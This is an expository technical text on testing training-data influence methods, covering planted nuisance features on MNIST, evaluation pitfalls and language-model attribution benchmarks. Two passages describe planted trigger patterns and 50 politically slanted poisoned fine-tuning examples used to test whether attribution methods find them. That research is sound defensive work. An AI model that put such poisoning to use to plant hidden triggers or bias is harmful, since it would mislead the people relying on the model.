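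Removing all 250 images at once would be a mistake. If no 4 in the training data has a positive sign, a positive sign becomes evidence against a 4, and the network will learn to use it. Removing 50 images causes a weaker version of the same imbalance. This is part of the true effect, so an accurate score should reproduce it.

Removing 4s also makes 4s rarer, which affects every query 4. Comparing the two signs avoids this problem because both groups contain the same number of 4s. Lee and colleagues had this problem with web text. Removing web blocks raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, so they could not attribute the 15 additional problems the model solved to the missing web text.

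Scores and losses have different units, so it is easier to compare a ratio. Let $E_{+}$ be the effect of removing same-digit images with the query's sign and $E_{-}$ the effect of removing those with the opposite sign. Then

$$N=\frac{E_{+}-E_{-}}{(E_{+}+E_{-})/2}$$

measures how much the sign matters relative to the digit. For the plain dot product, $N$ is about 4. If retraining gives 0.1, the method exaggerates the nuisance by a factor of 40. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ shrinks the planted contribution from ±81 to ±1, so its $N$ should be much closer to the retrained value. It should not be zero unless the retrained value is zero too.

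With 50 random inputs per image, there are no natural groups, because each query has its own pattern of similar and dissimilar noise. The experimenter can instead use the models already trained for the LDS to test whether shared noise has a real influence. For each query and subset, the experimenter adds up the noise products $u_m\cdot u_q$ over the subset's images of the same digit as the query, then checks whether models trained on subsets with a higher sum give the correct digit a higher probability. A clear relationship means that shared noise has a real influence, most likely because the network has memorised images by their noise. If there is no relationship, any dependence of the scores on the noise is an error.

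The same design works for the positive control, the patch on 90% of the 7s. Removing 25 patched 7s should hurt patched queries more than removing 25 plain 7s. A good correction lowers $N$ for the random sign without erasing this difference.

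## Mistakes in evaluating influence scores and how to detect them

Retraining more than a thousand models for every new score is tedious, even at five seconds per model, so researchers often use faster tests. A score can pass many of these tests without measuring influence.

### Class agreement taken as truth

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues turned class agreement into formal tests in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). A score passes the identical class test if the top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicts for the query. The identical subclass test first merges the classes at random into two, so that 4s and 7s may both carry the label A, and trains a model on the merged labels. If the query is a 4, the top-ranked example must still be a 4. The third test, the model randomisation test from the saliency-map literature, compares the ranking with one from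 an untrained network, and the two should be uncorrelated.

The table shows results for a small convolutional network trained on 5,500 MNIST digits. A random choice would pass the two class tests about 10% of the time.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass | Correlation with untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw pixels | 94% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Cosine of the last hidden layer | 99% | 89% | 0.24 |
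| Cosine of the gradients | 99% | 97% | −0.07 |
| Dot product of the gradients | 30% | 42% | −0.08 |
| Influence function | 9% | 12% | 0.05 |
| Influence function, normalised | 82% | 70% | 0.02 |

The pixel cosine doesn't use the network, yet it passes both class tests almost every time. The problem shows only in the last column. Passing the class tests is especially easy on MNIST because images of the same digit look alike. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the pixel cosine passed the identical class test only 29% of the time, while the gradient cosine stayed at 99%.

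Much of that 99% comes from the labels. In logistic regression, the gradient cosine, like the dot product, splits into an error factor and an input factor. Hanawa and colleagues point out that the error factor is never negative for two images with the same label. When they merged the CIFAR-10 classes so that the labels alone no longer determined the answer, the gradient cosine fell to 43%, compared with 31% for the pixels.

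"Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations" recommends the gradient cosine and advises against the plain influence function, whose top-ranked examples were often the same few images with very large gradients. That is reasonable for finding explanations that users would accept, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the gradient cosine measures influence better. For logistic regression on MNIST, the influence function passed the identical class test 26% of the time and the gradient cosine 100%. But Koh and Liang found that the influence function closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, so the test may well rank the less accurate score higher.

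*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard) objects to class tests because a model also learns a class by contrast with examples of other classes. Suppose a model gives a query image of a 4 a probability of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9. One training image is a 7, which the model gives 0.5 for 7 and 0.5 for 9, and another is a 4, which it gives 0.99 for 4 and 0.01 for 9. The error product with the query is 0.2 for the 7 and 0.008 for the 4. If both images resemble the query equally, a small gradient step on the 7 lowers the query's loss 25 times as much as a step on the 4, because it teaches the model that such shapes are not 9s. The gradient cosine ranks the 4 higher, with error cosines of 1 for the 4 and 0.5 for the 7, so it passes the class test.

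Anyone who sees images of other classes at the top of a list of influence scores can check those scores by directly measuring the quantity they are meant to estimate, such as the effect of a gradient step or of retraining.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard prefer a test with a planted cause. They added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of 0, relabelled them as 1 and trained 20 models. When a model misclassifies a new 0 with the trigger as a 1, the relabelled images should have the most influence. With scores averaged over the 20 models, every method passed on MNIST, but only TracIn and the gradient cosine passed on a similar dataset of handwritten letters. The test still needs a baseline. Among the training images labelled 1, the relabelled ones look most like the new 0s with the trigger, so comparing pixels within that label would probably pass as well.

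### Finding mislabelled examples taken as proof

Wrong labels are another planted cause. The usual test changes some of the training labels, trains a model and ranks every training example by its self-influence, which is its influence score on itself. The TracIn paper, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, explains that this works because a mislabelled example is an outlier, and training on it strongly reduces the loss on its own wrong label. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, TracIn ranked more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the training examples, while the two methods it was compared with ranked less than 50% there.

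Bae and colleagues report a similar rate for MNIST. They used a tenth of the dataset and gave 10% of the images random labels. Checking the 20% of images with the highest self-influence found over 80% of the mislabelled ones. Their baseline was checking images in random order, which would find 20%.

Ranking by loss would be a much harder baseline to beat. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that for self-influence, influence functions and TracIn in effect compute the size of each example's gradient. In logistic regression, the dot product of a gradient with itself is

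$$s(z,z)=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the output error and $x$ the image. Let $p$ be the probability of the given label, and suppose the rest falls on one other digit. Then $\lVert\delta\rVert^2=2(1-p)^2$, while the loss is $-\ln p$. Both rise as $p$ falls, so for equally bright images the two rankings are identical.

The loss may find wrong labels better than self-influence does when images differ in brightness. Suppose a thin 1 has a wrong label, with $p=0.05$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2=60$, and a bold 0 has the correct label, with $p=0.3$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2=140$. Self-influence is 108 for the 1 and 137 for the 0, so it ranks the correctly labelled image as more suspicious. The losses, 3.0 and 1.2, rank them correctly. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes self-influence as better grounded in theory than the size of the loss.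 That may be true of the inverse-Hessian version, which also accounts for how unusual an image is, but the theory doesn't show that it finds more wrong labels. A detection rate of 80% is evidence for influence only to the extent that it exceeds the loss's detection rate on the same data.

Mislabel detection has a further problem as a test for nuisance features, because it can miss them entirely. The term that the 50 planted inputs add to the score can be negative for two different images, but for an image paired with itself it is a sum of squares and always positive. At $s=5$ it adds about 1,250 to every image's $\lVert x\rVert^2$, give or take 250. The same noise that flips the sign of 41% of same-digit pairs therefore barely disturbs the ranking by self-influence. (If the network has used the noise to memorise its wrong labels, their errors shrink and detection does get worse.)

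The test also separates methods poorly. Yang and colleagues measured detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by the AUC, the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks above a random correct one. All the methods they tested had similar AUCs, even though the same kinds of method had LDS values from 0.10 to 0.16 on MNIST. Success on digits also doesn't guarantee success on other data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), flipped labels stood out clearly on MNIST but less clearly on chest X-rays.

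### A ranking from one run

In *F-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained an MLP on a subset of MNIST, then retrained it after swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. The image that had come first had a high influence score in the first run and a much lower one in the second. Across runs with more seeds, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions each selected noticeably different sets of images.

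Their own method, f-INE, asks how easily someone could detect an example's presence from the training run. After each epoch, it records how well the gradients of two batches match the query's gradient. One batch contains the example and the other doesn't. A threshold that tries to tell the two kinds of batch apart has a false positive rate $\alpha$ and a false negative rate $\beta$, and the influence is

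$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the batches are indistinguishable, both rates can be 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0. If both are 0.31, $\mu$ is about 1. f-INE keeps the largest value over all thresholds, which probably exaggerates weak influences when there are few epochs.

In the f-INE paper's tests, f-INE was much more consistent across seeds than TracIn, influence functions and TRAK. But when used to find mislabeled images in MNIST with 20% wrong labels, its recall was only 0.05% better than TracIn's. It beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85% on average. The near tie with TracIn suggests that mislabel detection barely measures instability across seeds, presumably because a wrong label produces a large error in almost every run, even if the scores of ordinary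 images change.

In a harder test, the method with more stable scores also found more of the planted examples. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on instructions that included 50 planted examples slanted against a politician. f-INE found more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three runs, relative to their average size.

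Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured the instability for a small convolutional network that distinguishes 0s from 1s. Between networks with different initial weights, the rank correlation of the scores was 0.87 for the gradient cosine, 0.83 for TracIn, 0.01 for influence functions and 0.04 for the leave-one-out effect itself. When both the initial weights and the data order changed, averaging over 20 models raised TracIn's correlation from 0.75 to 0.94 but left influence functions near zero. This correlation is therefore worth computing before interpreting any single list.

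### Missing baselines

A method should beat every simple alternative that could pass the same test. For the digits, these are cheap to run.

- **Random order.** Even this can be hard to beat. Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned language models on text data with planted label noise for *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained. On Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method did better than removing examples at random.
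- **Loss and gradient size.** Both belong in any test of mislabel detection. Gradient size is also useful when the same training images top the lists for many queries.
- **Similarity without gradients.** For images this means the cosine of the pixels and of the last hidden layer. For text, the counterparts are BM25 and a separate embedding model, which turns each text into a vector.
- **An untrained model.** If the test result is the same before and after training, it is not evidence about what the model learned.
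- **Shuffled labels.** The experimenter shuffles the training labels, trains until the network has memorised them and repeats the same-digit test with the original digits. A score that still ranks the original digit first is responding to the look of the images.

An untrained model is a surprisingly strong baseline. In a logistic regression with all weights at zero, every digit has a probability of 0.1. The dot product of two images' errors is then 0.9 if they have the same label and −0.1 if they don't. Since pixel products are not negative, any same-digit image that overlaps with the query scores higher than every image of another digit. The gradient dot product therefore ranks the same-digit image higher in 100% of comparisons before any training, compared with 96.8% for Fuchs's trained network on clean digits. Planted noise would also flip signs in the untrained model, so his two proxy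 tests mostly measure how gradients combine labels and inputs.

Comparing influence scores from a trained and an untrained model is misleading unless both models use the same label for the query. Hanawa and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.03 between gradient cosines from trained and untrained logistic regressions on MNIST. If same-digit images filled the top tenth of both rankings, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.27. The near-zero value suggests that they used each model's own prediction as the query's label, and an untrained model's prediction is usually wrong. Part of the apparent dependence on training would then come from the changed label.

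### Settings tuned on the test

Most influence methods have settings that theory doesn't determine, such as the damping, the projection size and the layers whose gradients enter the score. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot, even when they inverted the Hessian exactly. Projection size had a milder effect in the poisoning experiment by Panda and colleagues, where reducing it from 8,192 to 1,024 dimensions made detection slightly worse.

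Reporting the best of many settings overstates performance, even when the settings make no difference. Suppose 20 settings all have a true win rate of 70%, and the experimenter tests each on a separate set of 250 comparisons. The highest measured win rate will average about 75%. Using the same comparisons for all settings reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) normalises each self-influence score by a sum over top-ranked examples. It uses the top 10 for one image classifier and the top 100 for another, because these numbers worked best for detecting mislabelled data. The paper also evaluates the method on that task, so the reported AUC is probably a little too high unless the numbers were chosen using separate data.

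Choices of this kind can also harden into general advice. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues recommended computing influence in language models from the first layer, the word embeddings. They argued that in other layers the gradients of different examples largely cancel during training. The weights there barely move, but the large individual gradients still inflate the influence scores. Their measure of cancellation for a set of weights $W$ is

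$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_{z}\lVert\nabla_W L(z)\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert},$$

the summed size of the individual gradients divided by how far the weights actually moved.

Vitel and Chhabra tested this advice in November 2025 on newer and larger models, with three main influence methods and ten seeds per configuration. The embeddings did have the least cancellation, but cancellation correlated at most weakly (between −0.3 and 0.3) with the model's accuracy after filtering and retraining. On Mistral 7B, the best results came from early and middle attention layers, and the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%. On the much smaller RoBERTa-Large, TracIn still worked best on the embeddings, so the older advice may have been right for the kind of model and method it was based on.

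The new ranking of layers isn't final either, because it changes with how the scores are combined. With averaging, TracIn on Mistral's last layer ranked 12th among the configurations, but with a voting scheme it shared first place. Vitel and Chhabra also judge each run by its best test accuracy, which uses the test data to some extent, though they do this for every configuration.

In the digit experiments, it is easy to keep tuning separate from testing. The experimenter chooses the damping, projection and layers on one set of queries and networks, then freezes them and reports results on new ones. It is even better if the final test also uses a different nuisance, such as a shared pattern after tuning on private noise, because the settings may otherwise suit only the noise used for tuning.

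### Averages that hide failures

A method with a 70% win rate might win 70% of comparisons for every query, or it might win every comparison for seven digits and lose every comparison for the other three. Someone tracing a particular mistake needs to know which, so an evaluation should report the win rate for each digit and the share of queries with a win rate below 50%.

The result of a test also depends on how many top-ranked examples it checks. When Hanawa and colleagues required all ten top-ranked images to have the query's class, the success rate on MNIST dropped from 94% to 67% for the pixel cosine and from 82% to 59% for the normalised influence function, while the gradient cosine still reached 95%.

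Averaging can lose information inside the method as well. A score averaged over queries and layers may be near zero because strong positive and negative values cancel, or it may reflect a single very large value. In Vitel and Chhabra's voting scheme, each query and layer instead gives $k$ votes to the example with the lowest score, $k-1$ to the next, and so on. The examples with the most votes become candidates for removal. Voting improved TracIn and DataInf, an approximation to the influence function, on most of the datasets for Mistral, but made the gradient cosine worse. On Llama-3.2 1B, mislabelled examples clustered at both ends of the ranking, so many looked harmful and many looked helpful. An average rank or an AUC would mostly hide this pattern.

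Averaging over training runs can also hide differences between training points. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one point raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who trains ten models and keeps the best has more to gain from removing the second point.

### Intervals that are too narrow

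With 1,000 independent comparisons, a win rate of 70% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\cdot0.3/1000}$, or 1.4 points, and a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. Comparisons that share a query are not independent, because a query that is hard for the method tends to lose many of them. If each query has $m$ comparisons whose outcomes have a correlation of $r$, the margin for $N$ comparisons in total becomes

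$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr)}.$$

| Design | Correlation within a query | Equivalent independent comparisons | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries, 1 comparison each | not applicable | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 100 queries, 10 comparisons each | 0.3 | 270 | ±5 points |
| 10 queries, 100 comparisons each | 0.3 | 33 | ±16 points |

In practice the correlation is unknown, so a bootstrap is easier. The experimenter draws whole queries at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons for each one, recalculates the win rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. Comparisons that share a training image can also be correlated, especially when a few images with large gradients decide many of them. Resampling the training images as well accounts for this. The interval still leaves out the variation between networks.

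When two methods score the same pairs, the evaluation should use the comparisons that one method wins and the other loses, rather than each method's separate interval. On the noisy digits, normalisation appeared to win 9 more of 250 same-digit comparisons than the raw dot product. If the two scores disagreed on only 9 comparisons and normalisation won them all, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. If they disagreed on 25 and normalisation won 17 to 8, the figure would be 11%. Each method's win rate is the same in both cases, so a report should also give the number of disagreements.

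### Agreement between methods taken as validation

Methods that start from the same gradients share the same weaknesses, so similar rankings don't show that either method is right. With strong planted noise, the dot product and the cosine can agree closely while both get the sign wrong.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), Schoenegger and Roth measured how far such agreement extends. They compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or shared words. For each combination of model and dataset, they compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents.

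Their measures include the rank correlation between two methods' scores and how well one method's scores predict which of two documents the other ranks higher. For the second measure, they drew 2,000 pairs of documents per query and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the higher-ranked document from the difference in the first method's scores.

The methods grouped mostly by family, and the grouping was fairly stable across models and datasets. Only methods in the same family consistently predicted each other with more than 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one family is not a reliable substitute for another.

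Their prediction measure can make agreement look better than it is. The regression may learn a negative weight, so a method that ranks everything backwards counts as perfectly predictable. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall's $\tau$ of either 0.5 or −0.5. This probably explains why, within the gradient family, plain gradient similarity and a score with an approximate inverse Hessian predicted each other well but had negligible rank correlation. The two methods probably rank examples similarly on some queries and in reverse on others, so the correlations cancel out when averaged.

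Low agreement between two influence methods may only mean that they estimate different quantities. If they agree, the experimenter should compare their agreement on the network with planted noise to their agreement on an otherwise identical network without it. If agreement is higher on the noisy network, the methods probably agree because the noise affects both. Only an independent reference, such as retraining, can then show whether either method is right.

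### Mistakes, symptoms and checks

| Mistake | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Treating class agreement as truth | Pixel similarity passes too | Merge the classes; measure the effect of top-ranked images from other classes |
| Treating mislabel detection as proof of influence | Methods with different LDS values have similar AUCs | Rank by loss and by gradient size |
| Trusting a ranking from one run | Top images change with the seed or data order | Correlate scores across seeds, then average over models if that helps |
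| Leaving out baselines | The only comparison is with random order | Add pixels, hidden layers, an untrained model and shuffled labels |
| Tuning on the test | The best setting differs for each model or task | Freeze the settings, then use new queries, networks and nuisances |
| Reporting only averages | Some digits or queries lose almost every comparison | Report each digit's rate and the share of queries below 50% |
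| Treating shared queries as independent | Narrow intervals from few queries | Resample whole queries and training images; train several networks |
| Treating agreement as validation | Agreement only within a family, or more agreement with more noise | Compare with the clean twin and with retraining |

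## Repeating the controls in language models

Testing one planted sign on digits takes 1,250 training runs, which is too many for a language model. Researchers can still put known answers and irrelevant features into the training text, but they must use only a few runs.

### Invented facts and lookalike sentences

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, published in October 2026, introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which fine-tunes the open-weight language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In the main task, each of 50 invented functions returns one invented value, whatever number it is given. The names and values are new tokens, so the model can't have seen them in pretraining. Another language model wrote the training documents, which are about 140 words each and imitate tutorials, test suites, cheat sheets and other formats. Each query asks for a function's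 value with the phrase "The output of", which never appears in these documents.

When $N$ documents state a fact, the benchmark measures recall as the share of those documents that rank in the top $N$. A random ranking would score 0.02. The experimenters then varied $N$ or added lexical distractors, one for each document. A distractor is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the correct value but describes a different function. They trained three models per setting, differing only in data order.

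| Score | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | Average | Average with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Plain dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
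| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50. Much of this drop is due to compression, since TRAK with the larger projection still finds half the documents. EK-FAC's recall falls less, from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 does so well because every function has a unique name, which appears in both the query and the documents.

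The number of times a model sees each document also changes from left to right. Every model trains for about 1,000 steps, so it sees a document 200 times when $N=1$ and only four times when $N=50$. Each document also matters less when 49 others teach the same fact, so its true leave-one-out effect may be close to zero. The paper reports that the number of facts matters much less than repetition or distractors. That is true of most methods, but with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 for 50 facts to 0.22 for 100.

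A second task teaches models rules for sending everyday objects to one of two queues. For example, a suitcase may go to the queue "Birch" if it has a red strap and to "Cedar" otherwise, whatever its other three properties are. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties. With one document per rule, the models chose the right queue only 55% of the time, barely above chance, so the experimenters left that setting out. With more documents per rule, the models learned the rules, but gradient-based attribution stayed poor. EK-FAC had an average recall of 0.19 and the other gradient methods 0.10 or less, compared with 1.00 for BM25.

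The experimenters also found a nuisance they had not planted. Software often pads short texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Qwen3.5 can process this padding as if it were content, and the padding's gradient can then dominate the score, leaving the plain dot product no better than chance. Removing the padding before computing gradients fixed this. Such a bug is easy to mistake for a failure of the method, which is a good reason to start with a task where the correct ranking is known.

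The distractors may not be entirely irrelevant either. They are the only training texts in which the query's phrasing leads directly to the correct value, so a distractor could raise the probability of the right answer. As a group, though, they seem to lower accuracy. Without distractors, the models answered every query correctly once there were five or more documents per fact, while with distractors their average accuracy ranged from 78% to 99%. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of any one distractor, which would require retraining.

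### Why confident tokens lose their weight

A language model's gradient for a document is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is $L=-\ln p$. The paper compares it with the negative log-odds,

$$L_{\text{odds}}=-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Both depend on the parameters only through $p$, so the chain rule gives

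$$\nabla L=-\frac{1}{p}\nabla p,\qquad \nabla L_{\text{odds}}=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\nabla p,$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies the gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. This factor is the output error from the digit experiments, and it shrinks the gradient of tokens the model already predicts well. It is 0.01 at $p=0.99$ and 0.5 at $p=0.5$, so a fact the model has learned thoroughly can count 50 times less than a random word it is still unsure about.

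TRAK uses log-odds gradients but multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This weight was 0.007 to 0.009 for documents that state a fact, because the model had memorised them, and about 0.17 to 0.20 for distractors, roughly 20 to 30 times larger. Dropping the weight raised TRAK's recall with distractors from 0.01 to 0.85 when one document stated each fact, but recall stayed at zero when 50 documents did.

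The proposed repair uses log-odds gradients for every method and scores a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. With distractors, recall changed as follows:

| Method | Cross-entropy, mean of all tokens | Cross-entropy, sum | Log-odds, mean of all tokens | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
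| EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TracIn, compressed | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TrackStar | 0.03 | not applicable | 0.18 | not applicable | 0.13 |

The columns with sums show that the distractors also differ from the fact documents in length, which is a second nuisance feature. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240. Suppose each occurrence of the answer token contributes 1 to the score and all other tokens contribute nothing. A fact document with six occurrences then has a mean of 6/240, or 0.025, while a distractor with one occurrence has a mean of 1/12, or 0.083. The distractor ranks higher by mean, even though its sum is 1 and the fact document's is 6. Some of the damage that looks like confusion over wording therefore comes from dividing by length. If training gave every token equal weight, the sum also seems closer to the leave-one-out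 effect, because removing a document removes all of its tokens.

TrackStar can't benefit from switching to a sum, because it scales each document's gradient to length 1. The paper suggests that this scaling may give short documents a large weight, but does not test this. Such a weighting would be consistent with the sentence fragments that Sindlinger and colleagues found at the top of their lists.

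The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful about the near-perfect recall in the last column. Each value belongs to only one function and the fact documents repeat it several times, so counting the answer token should rank nearly all fact documents above the distractors without a model. Counting can't work in the queue task, because "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in every document, and the repaired scores there were much lower, at 0.31 for the dot product and 0.55 for EK-FAC. Distractors that matched the fact documents in length and number of answer tokens would make a harder test.

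Log-odds gradients also measure something slightly different from cross-entropy gradients. Training followed the cross-entropy gradient, which is very small in the finished model for a token at $p=0.99$. The same token may have had a large gradient earlier in training, before the model had learned the fact. Removing the factor $1-p$ perhaps recovers some of that earlier influence, which would make the score worse at predicting the effect of one more training step but better at finding the training examples that the fact came from.

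### What happened when the top documents were removed

The experimenters tested the repair on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of 1.56 million training examples, annotated to link each fact to the examples that state it. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, less than 1% of the data, and retrained with eight seeds. For comparison, they also retrained on all the data with the same seeds, and those models answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average.

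| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples among them | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds without the weight | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| Plain dot product, original | 8% | 7 |
| Plain dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |

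Here, retraining showed that log-odds helped all three gradient methods. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference, so whether that part of the repair helps may depend on how the benchmark's documents are built.

The last two rows matter more for designing a test. Removing every example annotated as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing EK-FAC's selection lowered it by 44, even though nearly three quarters of the annotated examples were still in the data. A method that retrieved exactly the annotated examples would have perfect recall but do poorly in this test. This is partly because the top-ranked examples also teach the model how to answer a whole type of question. Removing the log-odds selections lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by 8 to 15 points. The gap between supporting and influential documents should be smaller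 with invented functions, because no other text could have taught the model a function's value.

### Removing a property and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues, in November 2026, went the other way and took something out of the text on which they pretrained their GPT-2-type models. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Isolate.** Find all sentences with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and separate them from the rest of the corpus.
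2. **Verify.** Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. Keep only the test pairs for which the full model prefers the correct sentence and the filtered model doesn't.
3. **Recover.** Rank training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten have the property.

A test pair consists of a correct sentence $s^+$ and a minimally different wrong one $s^-$, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The ranking uses the difference between their influence scores,

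$$\Delta s(z)=s(z,s^+)-s(z,s^-).$$

A training sentence about boys or injuries should score about equally with both, so most of its score cancels, and what remains should depend mainly on the pronoun. The label test on digits used the same idea.

The table gives results for the largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | K-FAC, top ten | TrackStar, top ten | Gradient similarity, top ten |
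|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | 86% | 54% | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities for a model trained on openly licensed text, and at most 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts and K-FAC on grammar. The top-ten figures are approximate because the filters misclassified some sentences. In a hand-checked sample of question sentences, 62% of those the filter selected had the right structure, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had that structure.

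BM25 found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, compared with K-FAC's 30%, but the design almost guarantees that result. The two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so BM25's contrast searches for "himself", and the filter used the same kind of word match to label sentences as correct. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on the question sentences and worse everywhere else. For facts, the contrast cancels "Paris" and leaves only "France" against "Germany", so BM25 can't distinguish a sentence about both Paris and France from any other sentence about France. It improved a lot when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

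Someone tracing a real mistake may not have a matched wrong sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results to ranking by the contrast between the correct and wrong sentences for facts, questions and "there are" sentences. It did much worse for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", so a matched wrong sentence is worth writing in those cases.

### Indirect evidence, or a looser match

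Many of the top ten sentences lacked the property under study, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of those K-FAC ranked highest were still indirectly relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. A few expressed the right relation for a different entity, such as by naming the capital of another country.

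This could mean that the model learns from indirect evidence, which K-FAC correctly finds, or that K-FAC responds to partial overlap in wording. To tell these apart, we need to know how often random sentences contain the same cues, since negations and masculine pronouns are common in ordinary text. The hits themselves hint at word matching. When K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the pronoun matched the one in the query 96% of the time. For "there are" sentences, the quantifier matched in 89% of the hits.

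Removing the indirect sentences and retraining gives better evidence. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, William Dai and colleagues did this in 2026 for 15 grammatical phenomena. They found that removing the most influential sentences that lacked the direct property lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. So at least some of the indirect evidence is real, although this doesn't show that it accounts for most of the top ten.

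### What one seed leaves open

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with one seed, which they list as a limitation. Using one seed affects the verification step as well as the rankings. Because the full and filtered models see the data in a different order, they can disagree about a test pair for reasons unrelated to the missing sentences. The pairs that change in the opposite direction from the one expected give an idea of how often this happens.

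| Property and model | Only the full model correct | Only the filtered model correct |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", 5.6 billion tokens | 69 | 1 |
| Words like "anymore", 5.6 billion tokens | 33 | 1 |
| Reflexive pronouns, 5.6 billion tokens | 354 | 103 |
| Reflexive pronouns, 68 million tokens | 276 | 312 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 261 | 158 |

For the smallest model, removing sentences with reflexive pronouns produced more improvements than failures, so its 276 pairs are little evidence that it learned anything from those sentences. If chance alone explained the right-hand column and worked equally in both directions, about 29% of the 354 pairs and 61% of the 261 facts would be in the test by accident. These are probably overestimates, especially for facts, because filtering out sentences about Warsaw, for example, also removes a competing answer when the question is about the Czech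 capital. Any pair included by accident may have no cause for the influence method to find, which lowers the method's measured precision.

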